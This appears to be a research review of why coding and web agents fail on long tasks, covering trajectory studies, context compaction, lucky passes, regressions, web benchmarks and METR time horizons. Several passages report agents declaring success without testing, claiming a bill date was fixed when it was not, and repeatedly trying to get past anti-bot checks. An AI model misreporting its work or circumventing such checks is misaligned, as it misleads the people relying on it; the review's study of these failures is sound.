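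Running more rounds cannot correct a fault that affects every round, such as a memory limit that is too strict. Terminal-Bench 4.0 addresses this with a procedure from Anthropic. Its developers ran the tasks with ample time, memory and processing power, then set limits that do not affect the scores. The new version has fewer timeouts and errors than the previous one.

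## How coding agents fail on long tasks

A benchmark score measures how often an agent fails, but not where its runs go wrong. Studies of trajectories describe five patterns of failure in coding agents: a wrong early diagnosis that the agent never revisits, repeated actions without progress, requirements lost when the harness shortens the context, success declared without adequate testing, and working code broken by later changes. The best evidence that a pattern causes inconsistency would come from running one agent repeatedly on one task and finding the pattern only in the failed runs. Most studies compare different agents or different tasks instead.

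### What the trajectory studies compare

Comparing run lengths across different tasks can mislead. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) analysed 9,374 trajectories from 19 agents, built from 8 harnesses and 14 models. Each agent attempted the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified once. Every agent's failed runs were longer on average than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But on the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6.

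Task difficulty can produce this reversal. Suppose an agent's successful runs take 20 steps on an easy task and 60 on a hard one, while its failed runs take 15 and 50. If it passes nine of ten runs on the easy task and one of ten on the hard task, its successful runs will average 24 steps and its failed runs 46.5, even though failed runs are shorter on both tasks. Comparing agents on the same task removes this effect but introduces another, because stronger agents may take more steps.

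The largest study, *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026), covers 143,209 trajectories from 125 agents and includes repeated runs. On 110 Python tasks with five runs each, Badertdinov and Golubev compared 60 pairs of agents that shared a harness and had solve rates within one point of each other. They used six measures, such as the number of actions, the share spent exploring the code and the number of test runs. In 97% of the pairs, the agents differed clearly on at least three measures. When they split a single agent's runs into two halves, the halves differed that much only 0.8% of the time. An agent's behaviour on these measures is therefore fairly stable from run to run.

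Badertdinov and Golubev did not compare failed runs with successful ones, so their results can't show which habits cause failure. On one task, Claude Opus 5 averaged 62.4 actions and 12.4 test runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 15.0 actions and 3.4 test runs, but both models passed on all five attempts.

Shu, Chong and colleagues (*What Resolve Rate Hides*, 2026) collected 2,500 runs from five combinations of harness and model, each of which attempted every task in SWE-bench Verified once. They aligned failed runs with another agent's successful run of the same task. Few of these tasks should take a developer more than an hour, so studies that use this benchmark mostly show how agents fail over tens of steps, not days of work.

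The table shows what kind of comparison supports each pattern:

| Pattern | Main comparison | Shown by repeated runs of one agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong early diagnosis | Different agents on the same task | In one pair of runs |
| Repetition without progress | Different agents on the same task | No |
| Requirements lost from the context | None, only a plausible mechanism | No |
| Success declared without testing | Different agents on the same task | No |
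| Working code broken later | Earlier and later tasks in one project | No |

### A wrong early diagnosis

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) annotated 1,794 Terminal-Bench runs by hand, across seven models and three harnesses. Most failures came from what they call epistemic errors, in which the agent misunderstood something rather than carrying out a sound plan badly. These failures typically began within the first few steps and often stayed hidden until the agent could no longer recover.

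Mehtiyev and Assunção trace an example in Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. On high-resolution screens, the library doubles a figure's resolution internally. Each time a program saves and reloads the figure, the doubled value is doubled again, so the resolution grows from 200 to 400 to 800. The best agent found the right file and understood the doubling, but it tried to prevent the doubling by editing four files that handle the display. The developers fixed the bug with three lines that restore the original value before saving.

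This task is one of 12 with small fixes that all 19 agents failed, so there is no successful run to compare. The best agent found the right file in all 12, and the researchers attribute the failure in 10 of them to poor judgement about which part of the program to change.

The two Paginator runs show inconsistency more directly, since the same agent produced both on the same task, and only the successful run searched beyond a single file. Shu and colleagues looked for similar differences in many more runs, but they compared different agents. Depending on the pair of agents, 17% to 52% of failed runs worked on noticeably different functions from the successful run. The first such difference typically appeared about 20 steps before the failed run ended, but the researchers caution that it doesn't prove why the run failed.

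Many agents fail even though they find the right place to edit. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 16,758 trajectories in *Coherence Collapse*. In two common harnesses, SWE-agent and OpenHands, capable models had edited the correct functions in 60% to 69% of their failed runs. When agents misdiagnose a problem, they seem to be wrong about what to change more often than where to change it.

### Repetition without progress

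Mehtiyev and Assunção compare two runs of a Django task in the SWE-agent harness. The task needs a one-line fix to a function that drops digits when it formats numbers. Claude 4 Sonnet took 37 actions and GPT-4 took 36. Claude read the code, reproduced the bug, made one edit and checked it several times. GPT-4 found the right file but edited it repeatedly, causing 28 syntax errors, and never ran the project's tests.

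An agent can also recover from a loop. On a task from Astropy, an astronomy library, two agents took 32 steps each. Kimi K2 explored the code first, then made a series of failed edits and eventually got a test to pass. GPT-4 started editing at the first step and never got out of the cycle of edits and errors.

Both examples compare a stronger model with an older, weaker one. Across the 19 agents, those that waited longer before their first edit solved more tasks (correlation 0.68), but each agent waited about as long on simple tasks as on complex ones. This wait therefore can't by itself explain why an agent succeeds once and fails the next time.

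Repetition is also common in successful runs. Shu and colleagues define a search loop as at least ten reads or searches in a row without an edit or a test. They found one in 56.1% of failed runs and 41.1% of successful ones. Search loops were their most stable warning sign of failure, including on a second benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. But the loops also appeared in 34.2% of runs on easy tasks and 67.6% on hard ones, so task difficulty probably explains part of the gap between failed and successful runs.

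Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) collected 2,614 OpenHands runs by eight models on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks for *AgentLens* (not the benchmark of the same name). They analysed the 1,815 runs on the 47 tasks with at least five successes. Blind retries, in which an agent repeats much the same action after a failure, were about as common in successful runs (46.0%) as in failed ones (44.9%). Longer cycles of repeated actions were more common in failed runs (44.5% against 33.6%). These rates pool all the models and tasks, although the collection contains repeated runs that would allow a closer comparison.

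An agent can start looping after it has solved the task. In one Django run, GPT-4.1 made the correct one-line edit at step 6 and passed the relevant tests at step 43. It then explored for 57 more steps, mostly rereading the same directories. The run passed and used 2.6 million tokens.

### Requirements lost from the context

Most harnesses compact a long conversation by having a model summarise it. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) describes such a summary as a prediction of what the session will need later. Because the summary rewords the agent's situation, it can also change which questions look settled and how cautious the agent is.

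Suppose a user's first message forbids renaming any public function, and the agent then spends hours on the database. A summary written at that point may omit the rule because nothing recent depends on it. When the agent next tidies up the code, it may rename a function that other programs use. Another run of the same task could avoid the mistake only because its summary kept the rule.

The agent may lose the rule each time it summarizes again. *CliffCompaction* (2026) calls the gradual effect of repeated summaries "context drift" and proposes a method that avoids summaries. The method keeps the user's instructions and the model's output word for word through two compactions, then discards them. The agent never reads a distorted instruction, but it eventually loses old ones. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, instead has the model check after each summary whether critical information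 was lost, according to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026).

*TraceLab* (2026) examined 4,265 coding sessions and found compaction in 18.4% of Codex sessions and 4.5% of Claude sessions. Sessions with any compaction averaged 3.7 compactions. If each compaction summary had a 95% chance of keeping a given rule, the rule would survive four summaries 81% of the time. The 95% is a made-up figure, and the session counts don't measure how often agents lose a requirement this way.

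### Success declared without testing

Sahoo and colleagues describe five successful runs, each by a different model, on the same task from Requests, a Python library for fetching web pages. GPT-4o found the faulty line, fixed it, added a test, ran the relevant tests and reviewed its changes in 11 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 made an edit and stopped after four steps without testing anything.

Skipping tests is a poor predictor of failure on these benchmarks. Shu and colleagues found no recognised test near the end of the run, after the last edit, in 63.2% of successful runs and 58.2% of failed ones. Agents declared the task done without a passing test after the last edit in 7.6% of successful runs and 9.5% of failed ones. On SWE-bench Pro, both differences were reversed.

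Testing looks more useful when whole agents are compared. In Mehtiyev and Assunção's data, agents that devoted more of their steps to testing tended to solve more tasks (a correlation of 0.50), but one agent, built on ByteDance's Doubao, solved 78% of tasks with almost no testing. None of this evidence shows that testing is useless, since an agent may test more when a task is difficult or its first fix looks doubtful.

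### Lucky passes

Sahoo and colleagues call a run a lucky pass if it passes the hidden tests through a poor process. To find these runs, they merge other successful runs of the same task into a map of known solutions. They score each run from 0 to 100, mainly on how much of the map it covers and whether it moves sensibly from reading to editing to testing. A successful run that scores below 47 counts as lucky. Of 1,136 successful runs, 122 (10.7%) were lucky. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 18.7%.

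| Type of lucky pass | Runs | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Trial and error | 42 | Repeats attempts until one works |
| Incomplete fix | 41 | Fixes only part of the problem, and the tests miss the rest |
| Quick and untested | 19 | Stops within eight steps without testing |
| Unusual but valid | 15 | Follows a sound route unlike the known ones |
| Excessive exploration | 5 | Searches at length without focus |

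The "lucky" label partly measures how unusual a run is. In one run with this label, GPT-5.2-Codex reproduced a bug, fixed it and confirmed the fix, but its route covered only 11% of the map. Leaving out the unusual but valid runs lowers the overall rate to 9.4%.

Some lucky passes may instead be due to a faulty checker. On the Requests task, GPT-4.1 passed without making an edit, and GPT-5.3-Codex passed after writing only a script to reproduce the bug. Hidden tests for a real bug should fail if the code hasn't changed, so either an edit is missing from the logs or the checker sometimes passes the original code. This task accounts for 16 of the 122 lucky passes, so its checker is worth running several times on the unedited project.

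Pass^k counts a lucky pass as a full success. If an agent passes a task five times out of five but one pass is lucky, its pass^2 is 100%. Counting only the other four passes as successes lowers it to C(4, 2)/C(5, 2), or 60%. The lower figure may be the better forecast if the agent succeeded by trial and error, which may not work next time. But an incomplete fix that the tests can't detect will pass every time, so repeating the run won't expose it. A team that needs dependable work should record whether each successful run tested its changes, and have someone check that the tests cover the whole request.

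### Working code broken by later changes

An agent can undo correct work within a single run. Kim and colleagues call this coherence collapse, and it was the most common type of failure among failed runs that had edited the correct functions. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that, on a Django task with a two-line fix, the best agent reached the correct fix and then abandoned it.

In longer projects, a new feature can break an old one. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 36 programming problems, each split into three to eight rounds. In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files for text. Later rounds add more programming languages, searches by code structure, and automatic fixes. The agent sees each round's specification only when that round begins, and must extend its own earlier code. The hidden tests cover the new features and everything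 from previous rounds.

None of the 15 models completed a whole problem. The table shows four of them:

| Model | Rounds passing all tests | Rounds passing the new tests | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 26.0% | 0.64 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.7% | 18.9% | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 20.9% | 0.76 |

GPT-5.5 passed all the new tests in 55 of the 196 rounds, but in 26 of those it failed at least one test from an earlier round. Some of these failures come from old bugs rather than newly broken code, because a bug from the first round that the agent never fixes also causes failures in later rounds. On average, the models passed the core tests 64.6% of the time in the first round and 35.5% in the last, while the cost per round more than doubled.

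Erosion measures how much of a program's complexity is in its most complex functions. Each function's weight is its cyclomatic complexity (the number of independent paths through it) times the square root of its length in lines. Erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with a complexity above 10. If a program has one function with 16 paths and 100 lines, and four functions with 4 paths and 25 lines each, the first has a weight of 160 and the other four have weights of 20 each, so erosion is 160/240, or 0.67.

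Erosion increased over the rounds in 77% of the agents' projects. In one project, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding to its main function, which grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight rounds, with separate but nearly identical code for each of seven command-line options. Among 473 human-written Python projects, erosion increased in 53%, and its average level was half that of the agents' code (0.34 against 0.68). Orlanski and colleagues also report that erosion grows five times faster in agents' code. That comparison is less certain, because they measured growth in the human projects between sampled commits, and the work done between two commits may be more or less than one round.

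Cleaner code did not lead to more passing rounds. When the researchers told three GPT models to avoid wordy and overcomplicated code, erosion fell by 34% to 58%, but the share of rounds passing all tests stayed the same for one model and fell for the other two. GPT-5.5's share fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. The comparison may exaggerate the drop because the figures without the instruction come from each model's best run. Still, it gives no sign that messy code was the main reason for the failures.

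Agents also struggle with regressions in real projects. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the history of seven open-source projects as 98 development goals and had 12 models work through them in sequence. Scores combined how complete the new features were with how well the models avoided regressions. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 38.03%, and no model fully completed more than 13.37% of the goals. Agents kept adding features at a steady rate, but errors built up faster than they could fix them. The paper contrasts these scores with scores above 80% on isolated tasks, but the difference would measure the effect of continuous work only if the tasks and scoring were the same. *SWE-CI* (2026) tested 20 models and also found that regressions were a particular weakness.

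Agents don't always fail on long projects, however. *Persistent Recursive Worlds Enable Autonomous Software Evolution* (2026) describes agents that built a 219,676-line C compiler from scratch over 1,019 separate sessions. Agents in later sessions had the code, written rules for each directory and automatic checks from earlier ones. In SlopCodeBench, by contrast, agents never see the tests. Checks that persist between sessions may therefore prevent many regressions, but one successful project can't establish this without a comparison run that omits the checks.

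### Long context or harder tasks?

Zhao and colleagues found that most of these failures begin in the first few steps, when the agent has little history to read. This suggests that the long context that builds up during a task doesn't trigger most failures, though it might make the mistake harder to notice later.

SlopCodeBench partly tests whether long conversations cause the decline, because every round starts with a fresh conversation. Results still get worse over the rounds, so a long conversation can't be the only cause. The agent has more code to read in each new round, and later rounds may also be harder. In the search tool, for example, matching the structure of code is harder than matching text.

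A run can get longer without becoming more wasteful. When Badertdinov and Golubev raised Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest they tested, its runs grew from 31.3 to 54.4 actions, but the number of actions after its last useful edit or passing test barely changed, from 6.1 to 5.6.

Benchmarks of larger tasks usually change length and difficulty together. In *SWE-EVO* (2025), agents must make all the changes for a new release of an existing project, and an average of 793 tests per task check for regressions. According to *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), GPT-5 in the OpenHands harness solved 21% of these tasks, compared with 65% on SWE-bench Verified. The changes span 21 files on average, so an agent has to read and design more, and can break more code.

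For tasks of a few dozen steps, the evidence suggests that coding agents fail mainly because the tasks are difficult rather than because the context is long. There is much less evidence about runs long enough for the conversation to be summarised several times, or about whether models tend to repeat their own earlier errors. To separate the causes, researchers could stop an agent partway through a task and restart it many times from the same files, giving it the full conversation in some runs, a summary in others and only the original instructions in the rest.

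## How web agents fail on long tasks

Unlike most coding agents, a web agent often has no checker for its task and can't undo a mistake, such as booking the wrong flight. It can read the page but not the database behind it, so it sees only part of what it is changing. The page may also differ from run to run, since websites change prices and layouts, show different versions to different visitors, and block traffic that looks automated.

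*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 153 everyday tasks, such as making purchases and applying for jobs, across 144 live websites. Its software blocked the one request that would have placed the order or sent the application. This makes the test safe, but the test can't show what an agent does after an order goes through.

### Success reported for a wrong record

*SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 23 real business applications installed on the researchers' own machines instead of on live websites. Most of the 106 tasks involve several applications, and the models averaged between 140 and 324 steps per task. A run earns partial credit for each correct final record but passes only if every record is correct. None of the 14 models passed more than 3.8% of the tasks, although the best earned 43.9% of the available credit.

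In one task, the agent approves a $10,350 expense claim in a personnel system, enters and pays the matching bill in an accounting system, and logs the work in a customer database. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.80 out of 1. Its trajectory shows how an error survived after the agent had noticed it:

1. At step 124, the agent saw that the bill was dated 19 March instead of 20 March and clicked the edit button to correct it.
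2. By step 165, it had paid the bill and ticked it off its to-do list without checking the date again.
3. At step 210, it reported that the bill was dated 20 March. The date in the database was still 19 March.

Shi and colleagues suggest that the agent's final report reflected its plan rather than what it had observed. The accounting software's time-zone conversion could also shift a date by one day, but the agent could have caught that too by reopening the bill.

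In another task, Claude Opus 4.6 had to add a company, Arcturus Digital, as a customer. It also entered the name of the company's contact, Elena Vasquez, and the software created a personal customer under her name instead. The agent then attached two invoices, a payment and a journal entry to the wrong customer. It later took a balance report listing "Elena Vasquez (Arcturus Digital)" with the expected $55,000 as confirmation. Checks worth 10 of the task's 33 points depended on having the right customer. Three other models created the company correctly but still failed some of those checks, so avoiding this mistake might not have earned all 10 points.

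In both runs, the agent's own report could not replace a checker. Similarly, most failed runs in ThinkingBox-Bench ended with the agent saying the task was done and mentioning no problems.

### The same expense claim in repeated runs

Three models attempted the expense task three times each, and the researchers restored the applications to the same starting state before every run:

| Run | Qwen 3.6 Plus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro |
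|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Second | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Third | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

Qwen matched Claude's score in one run and made almost no progress in another, while Doubao failed to the same extent every time. On a task about a workplace grievance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.21, 0.68 and 0.

Pass/fail measures would not show these differences. None of the runs in the table completed the task, so all three models have a pass@3 of zero and perfect outcome consistency. When agents almost never finish a task, researchers need partial scores to see how much the agents' runs vary.

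However, a higher partial score is not always better for the user. A run that stops early leaves most of the work undone, which is easy to notice. Claude's run left a paid bill with the wrong date, which is harder to notice because Claude reported that the date was right.

Across four models, the best of three runs averaged about 8 points more credit than a single run. Shi and colleagues argue that the environment can't explain this variation because it starts out identical in every run. They attribute it to early choices, such as which application to open first or how long to keep trying an unfamiliar form. Their explanation is plausible, but resetting the data doesn't control how quickly each page loads. On OSWorld, results still varied between runs after researchers removed the model's randomness.

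### Stalls at forms and final buttons

On live websites, agents often get stuck before finishing. The best model in ClawBench, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 33.3% of the tasks. Its failed runs had a median of 120 tool calls, compared with 64 for successful runs. Zhang and colleagues found that in many failed runs, the agent repeatedly tried to get past anti-bot checks or reach the final submission. As in the coding studies, part of the gap in tool calls may arise because harder tasks take more calls and fail more often.

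Models also stopped for different reasons. GLM-5 reached the 30-minute limit in 69 of its 153 runs. GPT-5.4 averaged only 13 tool calls per task and ended 85 runs by exiting. For six of the eight models, many failed runs reached the final confirmation page but never submitted the request. These runs count as failures, although a user might want an agent to stop and ask before it spends money.

Web agents also stall for reasons other than anti-bot checks. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) describes a human review of 165 tasks on copies of websites that the evaluators control. Among 102 failed runs by GPT-5.5, common problems included scrolling loops, unfinished searches and premature answers.

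### Repeating an action that has already worked

Suppose an agent presses "Place order" and a brief network delay keeps the confirmation page from loading. If the agent presses the button again without checking the order history, it may buy the item twice. In another run, the page might load normally and the agent would buy only one.

There is little direct evidence of this pattern. Shi and colleagues found agents repeatedly clicking on controls that did nothing, which wastes steps but changes no records. ClawBench blocks the final request, so it can't detect duplicate orders.

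In 340 of 846 runs (40%) of a task about freight charges in *ShellBench*, a benchmark of everyday tasks, the agent failed a requirement not to recommend a duplicate payment, a wrong invoice total, or a May payment that included June charges. The published count doesn't separate these errors. The agents only recommended payments and didn't make any.

### Outdated pages and lost constraints

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks based on patterns in more than ten million requests to personal assistants. The tasks cover office work, such as reconciling receipts and answering email, and web research, such as choosing a restaurant. The agents use a terminal, tool calls and simulated applications, but don't browse live websites. They search folders that typically hold nearly 200 files, including emails, spreadsheets and saved web pages.

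Some of the saved pages are out of date. In a task about a trip to Oxford, the agent has to reject a train page saved for an earlier trip, and must not keep a nonrefundable seat if that would leave no one to do a pickup. It failed this requirement in 39% of runs. In another task, the agent has to make sure that someone collects a child from school between 3:45 and 4:10 pm, and it failed in 76% of runs. An agent can fail either requirement just by not mentioning the problem, so these figures don't measure how often it relied on the old page or forgot the child.

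Agents also lose track of constraints on live websites. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the agent has to compare a sneaker's price from its maker and from several large retailers. Claude Haiku 5.5 listed five offers, which was enough, but they all came from a single retailer, so they did not allow the comparison the user wanted.

An agent can open a current page and still give an outdated answer. An agent built on GPT-5.6 Luna was asked about the next meeting of a research conference and wrote "Nashville", although the page it cited gave Seattle. Huang and colleagues explain that the model used the city of an earlier meeting without checking it against the page.

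Sometimes an agent finds an important fact but leaves it out of its answer. In one task, GPT-6.1 Sol discovered that the official wage figures for software developers also included quality-assurance analysts and testers, but it didn't mention this in its table or summary. Among four high-scoring agents, such omissions made up more than half of the cases in which the output missed something the user needed but had not explicitly requested.

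### How often ShellBench runs agree

In *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*, Koc (2026) reported results from 53,100 runs of 12 models in five harnesses. The December version of the paper extends this to 19 models and 84,600 runs. GPT-6 Astra has the highest pass@1 in both, at 62.5%.

The researchers ran each task three times with every combination of model, harness and reasoning effort. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once (pass@3) in 75.1% of these groups of three and every time (pass^3) in 48.8%, so its results were mixed in about a quarter of them. Across all the agents in the December version, pass@3 was 59.9% and pass^3 was 26.5%, so a third of the groups had mixed results. GPT-6 Astra's two rates come from the same three runs, although *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes its success rate as falling from 75% to 49% when the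 test was repeated.

The harness can affect consistency as well as the success rate:

| Harness | GPT-6 Astra, pass@1 | GPT-6 Astra, pass^3 | Claude Fable 5.2, pass@1 | Claude Fable 5.2, pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pi | 65.3% | 52.7% | 61.0% | 48.3% |
| Hermes | 64.7% | 51.3% | 65.3% | 53.0% |
| OpenClaw | 62.4% | 47.7% | 60.0% | 45.0% |
| Claude Code | 55.4% | 37.7% | 63.0% | 44.7% |
| Codex | 64.7% | 54.7% | 60.0% | 44.0% |

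With Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.2 had its second-highest pass@1 but its second-lowest pass^3. Each pass^3 figure is based on 300 groups of runs, so gaps of two or three points may be due to chance. The 17-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's results in Codex and Claude Code is much too large to be due to chance.

Some of the disagreement between runs may come from the judge, as Koc acknowledges, because each run was graded only once. The judge is a language model for 90 of the 100 tasks. Human reviewers agreed with the model on 250 of 278 decisions about single criteria, but a run passes only if it meets every criterion, so small errors add up. Suppose an agent always does a task correctly, the task has eight criteria, and the judge wrongly rejects each one 2% of the time at random. The agent would then pass 85% of its runs (0.98⁸) and all three runs only 62% of the time.

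Strict pass criteria can also hide how consistently agents choose the same answer. In a task about choosing a restaurant, 828 of 846 runs picked the right one, but only 220 passed. Of the rest, 518 failed only because the agent didn't name all the files that supported its choice, which the user had asked for.

### Long tasks on live websites

*Odysseys* (Jang, Koh et al., 2026) contains 200 tasks that require agents to work across several live websites. In one, the agent has to find exactly ten knee surgeons in New York, confirm from each surgeon's own page that they perform the right operations, enter them in a spreadsheet and leave every page open. Claude Opus 4.6 met all the requirements in 44.5% of the tasks, with success rates of 97.8% on easy tasks and 11.0% on hard ones. It reached the 100-step limit in 39% of the tasks, so some failures may be due to that limit.

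The two leading models tended to fail in different ways. In half of the 12 runs in which Claude met none of the requirements, it kept gathering information and never produced the document the user wanted. GPT-5.4 met none of the requirements in seven runs, and in four of those it wrote a detailed plan and then stopped after at most a few steps. Both models got stuck on very broad tasks, such as planning a trip to all 30 Major League Baseball stadiums, where they never got past collecting the schedules.

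The main results give one success rate per model, so they don't show whether repeated runs agree. Measuring that agreement would also require an accurate judge. On 120 of Claude's runs, the judge from Online-Mind2Web, an earlier live-web benchmark, agreed with human reviewers 75% of the time. A judge that graded each requirement separately agreed with them on 93% of the final verdicts. If researchers compared repeated runs using the less accurate judge, much of the apparent inconsistency could come from grading mistakes.

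EverydayBench has 77 tasks on live websites, such as comparing products and planning trips, and the two best agents passed 54.55% of them. The researchers ran three agents twice, 30 days apart, and graded each set of outputs soon after the run. Average scores changed little and the agents stayed in the same order, but on individual tasks, 43 of 342 pairwise comparisons did not keep their order. This could be due to the agents, the websites or the judge.

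The study also leaves out a common kind of inconsistency, in which a timeout or technical error interrupts a run. The researchers discarded such runs and tried again until one finished without interruption, but a user whose agent gets stuck halfway through a booking would count that as a failure.

### Telling agent inconsistency from website change

If an agent succeeds at a web task today and fails a month later, either the agent or the website may be responsible. Researchers can separate the two in three ways:

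| Method | What it keeps the same | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Run the agent on frozen copies of websites | The content of the pages | Live changes, anti-bot checks and some differences in timing |
| Run the agent several times at once on live websites | The date | Page versions that differ between visitors, and runs that interfere with one another |
| Regrade old outputs later | The agent's output | Whether a new run would have adapted to the changes |

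Frozen copies of websites are the simplest way to study the agent itself. WebArena uses them, and a newer version, WebArena-Verified, adds audited tasks and a checker that always gives the same verdict on the same result (*Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, 2026). In *TimeWarp* (2026), fixed rules grade 229 of the 231 goals, so nearly all the grading is exactly repeatable.

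But frozen copies can be hard to maintain. *Web$hell* (2026) reports results for only 789 of WebArena-Verified's 812 tasks, because the other 23 need a copy of Wikipedia that the researchers could not download. For a different benchmark, *Web$hell* excludes tasks whose live pages have changed. The remaining tasks come from unusually stable pages, which may make web agents look more consistent than they are in everyday use.

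Researchers also can't use a frozen website to test how an agent handles change unless they alter the site deliberately. *WebPageBench* (2026) lets them rerun a task with a different version of one control and compare the two trajectories. This is worth testing because even cosmetic changes made one agent less consistent on OSWorld. Researchers would need several runs with each version to separate the effect of the new control from ordinary variation between runs.

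Running an agent several times at once gives an estimate of its inconsistency on live websites. Suppose pairs of runs started together disagree on 20 of 100 tasks on average, while pairs started a month apart disagree on 26. If the model and harness haven't changed, changes to the websites account for roughly the extra 6. The estimate requires many pairs, because both counts vary by chance. Simultaneous runs can also affect each other. One may reserve the last table at a restaurant before the other can, or a website may block both because they come from the same IP address.

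Regrading the same answers over time shows how quickly they go out of date. Huang and colleagues graded one set of agents' outputs three times, checking the claims against the live pages they cited. The average score fell from 68.98% at first to 63.01% after 20 days and 61.42% after 30. The judge's grading varied too little to explain the drop, since the average varied by less than one point when it graded another set of outputs five times. The drop therefore mostly reflects changes on the web, which may include pages becoming unavailable as well as information going out of date.

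An old output can score lower when regraded even if the task hasn't become harder. If a shop raises a price, last month's answer becomes wrong, but a new run can read the new price. This fits the repeated runs, which showed no systematic decline over 30 days. Regrading also works only for answers that someone can check against a page, so it can't show whether an agent would place the same order again.

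Researchers can learn more from any of these methods if they save the pages the agent received in each run. ClawBench already records screenshots, network traffic and browser actions. If the agent received the same page in two runs but clicked different buttons, the website's content did not cause the difference. If the pages differed before the agent's actions did, researchers can show each version to the agent many times and measure how much its next action depends on the page.

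## How success falls as tasks get longer

Every extra step gives an agent another chance to make a mistake. If an agent gets each step right with probability q and any mistake ruins the result, it completes n steps with probability qⁿ. It would therefore complete a 100-step task 37% of the time if it got each step right with 99% probability, and 90% of the time with 99.9% probability. Its success rate falls to one half after about 69 steps at 99% and about 693 steps at 99.9%, so an agent that errs a tenth as often can complete tasks about ten times as long with the same success rate.

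### When step errors don't simply compound

This calculation assumes that the agent never recovers from a mistake, that every step is equally hard, and that mistakes on different steps are independent, but none of these is true of real agents.

An agent that makes mistakes on 1% of steps but repairs half of them has an effective error rate of 0.5% per step, which raises its success rate over 100 steps from 37% to 61%. If it repairs nine in ten, its success rate rises to 90%. Coding agents can often make such repairs, but web agents often can't.

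Steps also differ in difficulty. Suppose 99 steps of a task succeed 99.9% of the time, but one, such as deciding which part of a program to change, succeeds only half the time. The agent then completes the task 45% of the time. Another 100 easy steps would lower this only to 41%. Using just the first task's average success rate per step (99.4%) would give predictions of 55% for that task and 30% for the longer one.

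Mistakes may also cluster in certain runs. Suppose half of an agent's runs start with a correct diagnosis and succeed on 99.9% of steps, while the other half start with a wrong one and succeed on 98.1%. The average is 99%, and the agent completes 100 steps 53% of the time. If every run had the same 99% rate, it would do so only 37% of the time. The difference arises because most of the mistakes occur in the runs that start with a wrong diagnosis.

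### METR's time horizon

METR avoids these assumptions by directly measuring how success changes with the time a task takes a person. It introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, expanded the suite to 228 tasks. The tasks cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and take a person from a second to more than 20 hours. A program can check every result, which makes the tasks tidier than most real work.

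For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the work and takes the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so one hour and four hours average to two hours. METR uses an expert's estimate for the other 29% of tasks, which have no valid human timing according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). Each agent usually attempts every task six or eight times.

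METR then fits a logistic curve to each agent's results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p(t) is the predicted success rate on a task that takes a person time t. The curve passes through 50% when t equals h, so h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls around that point. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is 10 hours, the 80% horizon is 2.5 hours when β is 1 and about 1 hour when β is 0.6.

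| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The first five rows are METR's January 2026 estimates. The last is from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the exact number literally. Claude Opus 4.6 solves most of the tasks in the suite, which has few very long ones. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

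The longest horizon among available models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. On the 228-task suite, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updates this estimate to 3.6 months, using a longer task suite. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year.

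### Always solved or solved half the time

An agent that always solves the same half of the tasks can have the same 50% horizon as one that solves each task half the time, because the horizon depends only on the average success rate at each task length.

METR describes GPT-5 as somewhere in between. On an earlier version of the suite, where its estimated horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

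An agent's repeated runs of a task end the same way more often than they would if the runs were independent, but not always. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a count by Nguyen and Fithian, who found that in METR's data all of an agent's runs of a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases. If the runs were independent, the figure would be about 60%.

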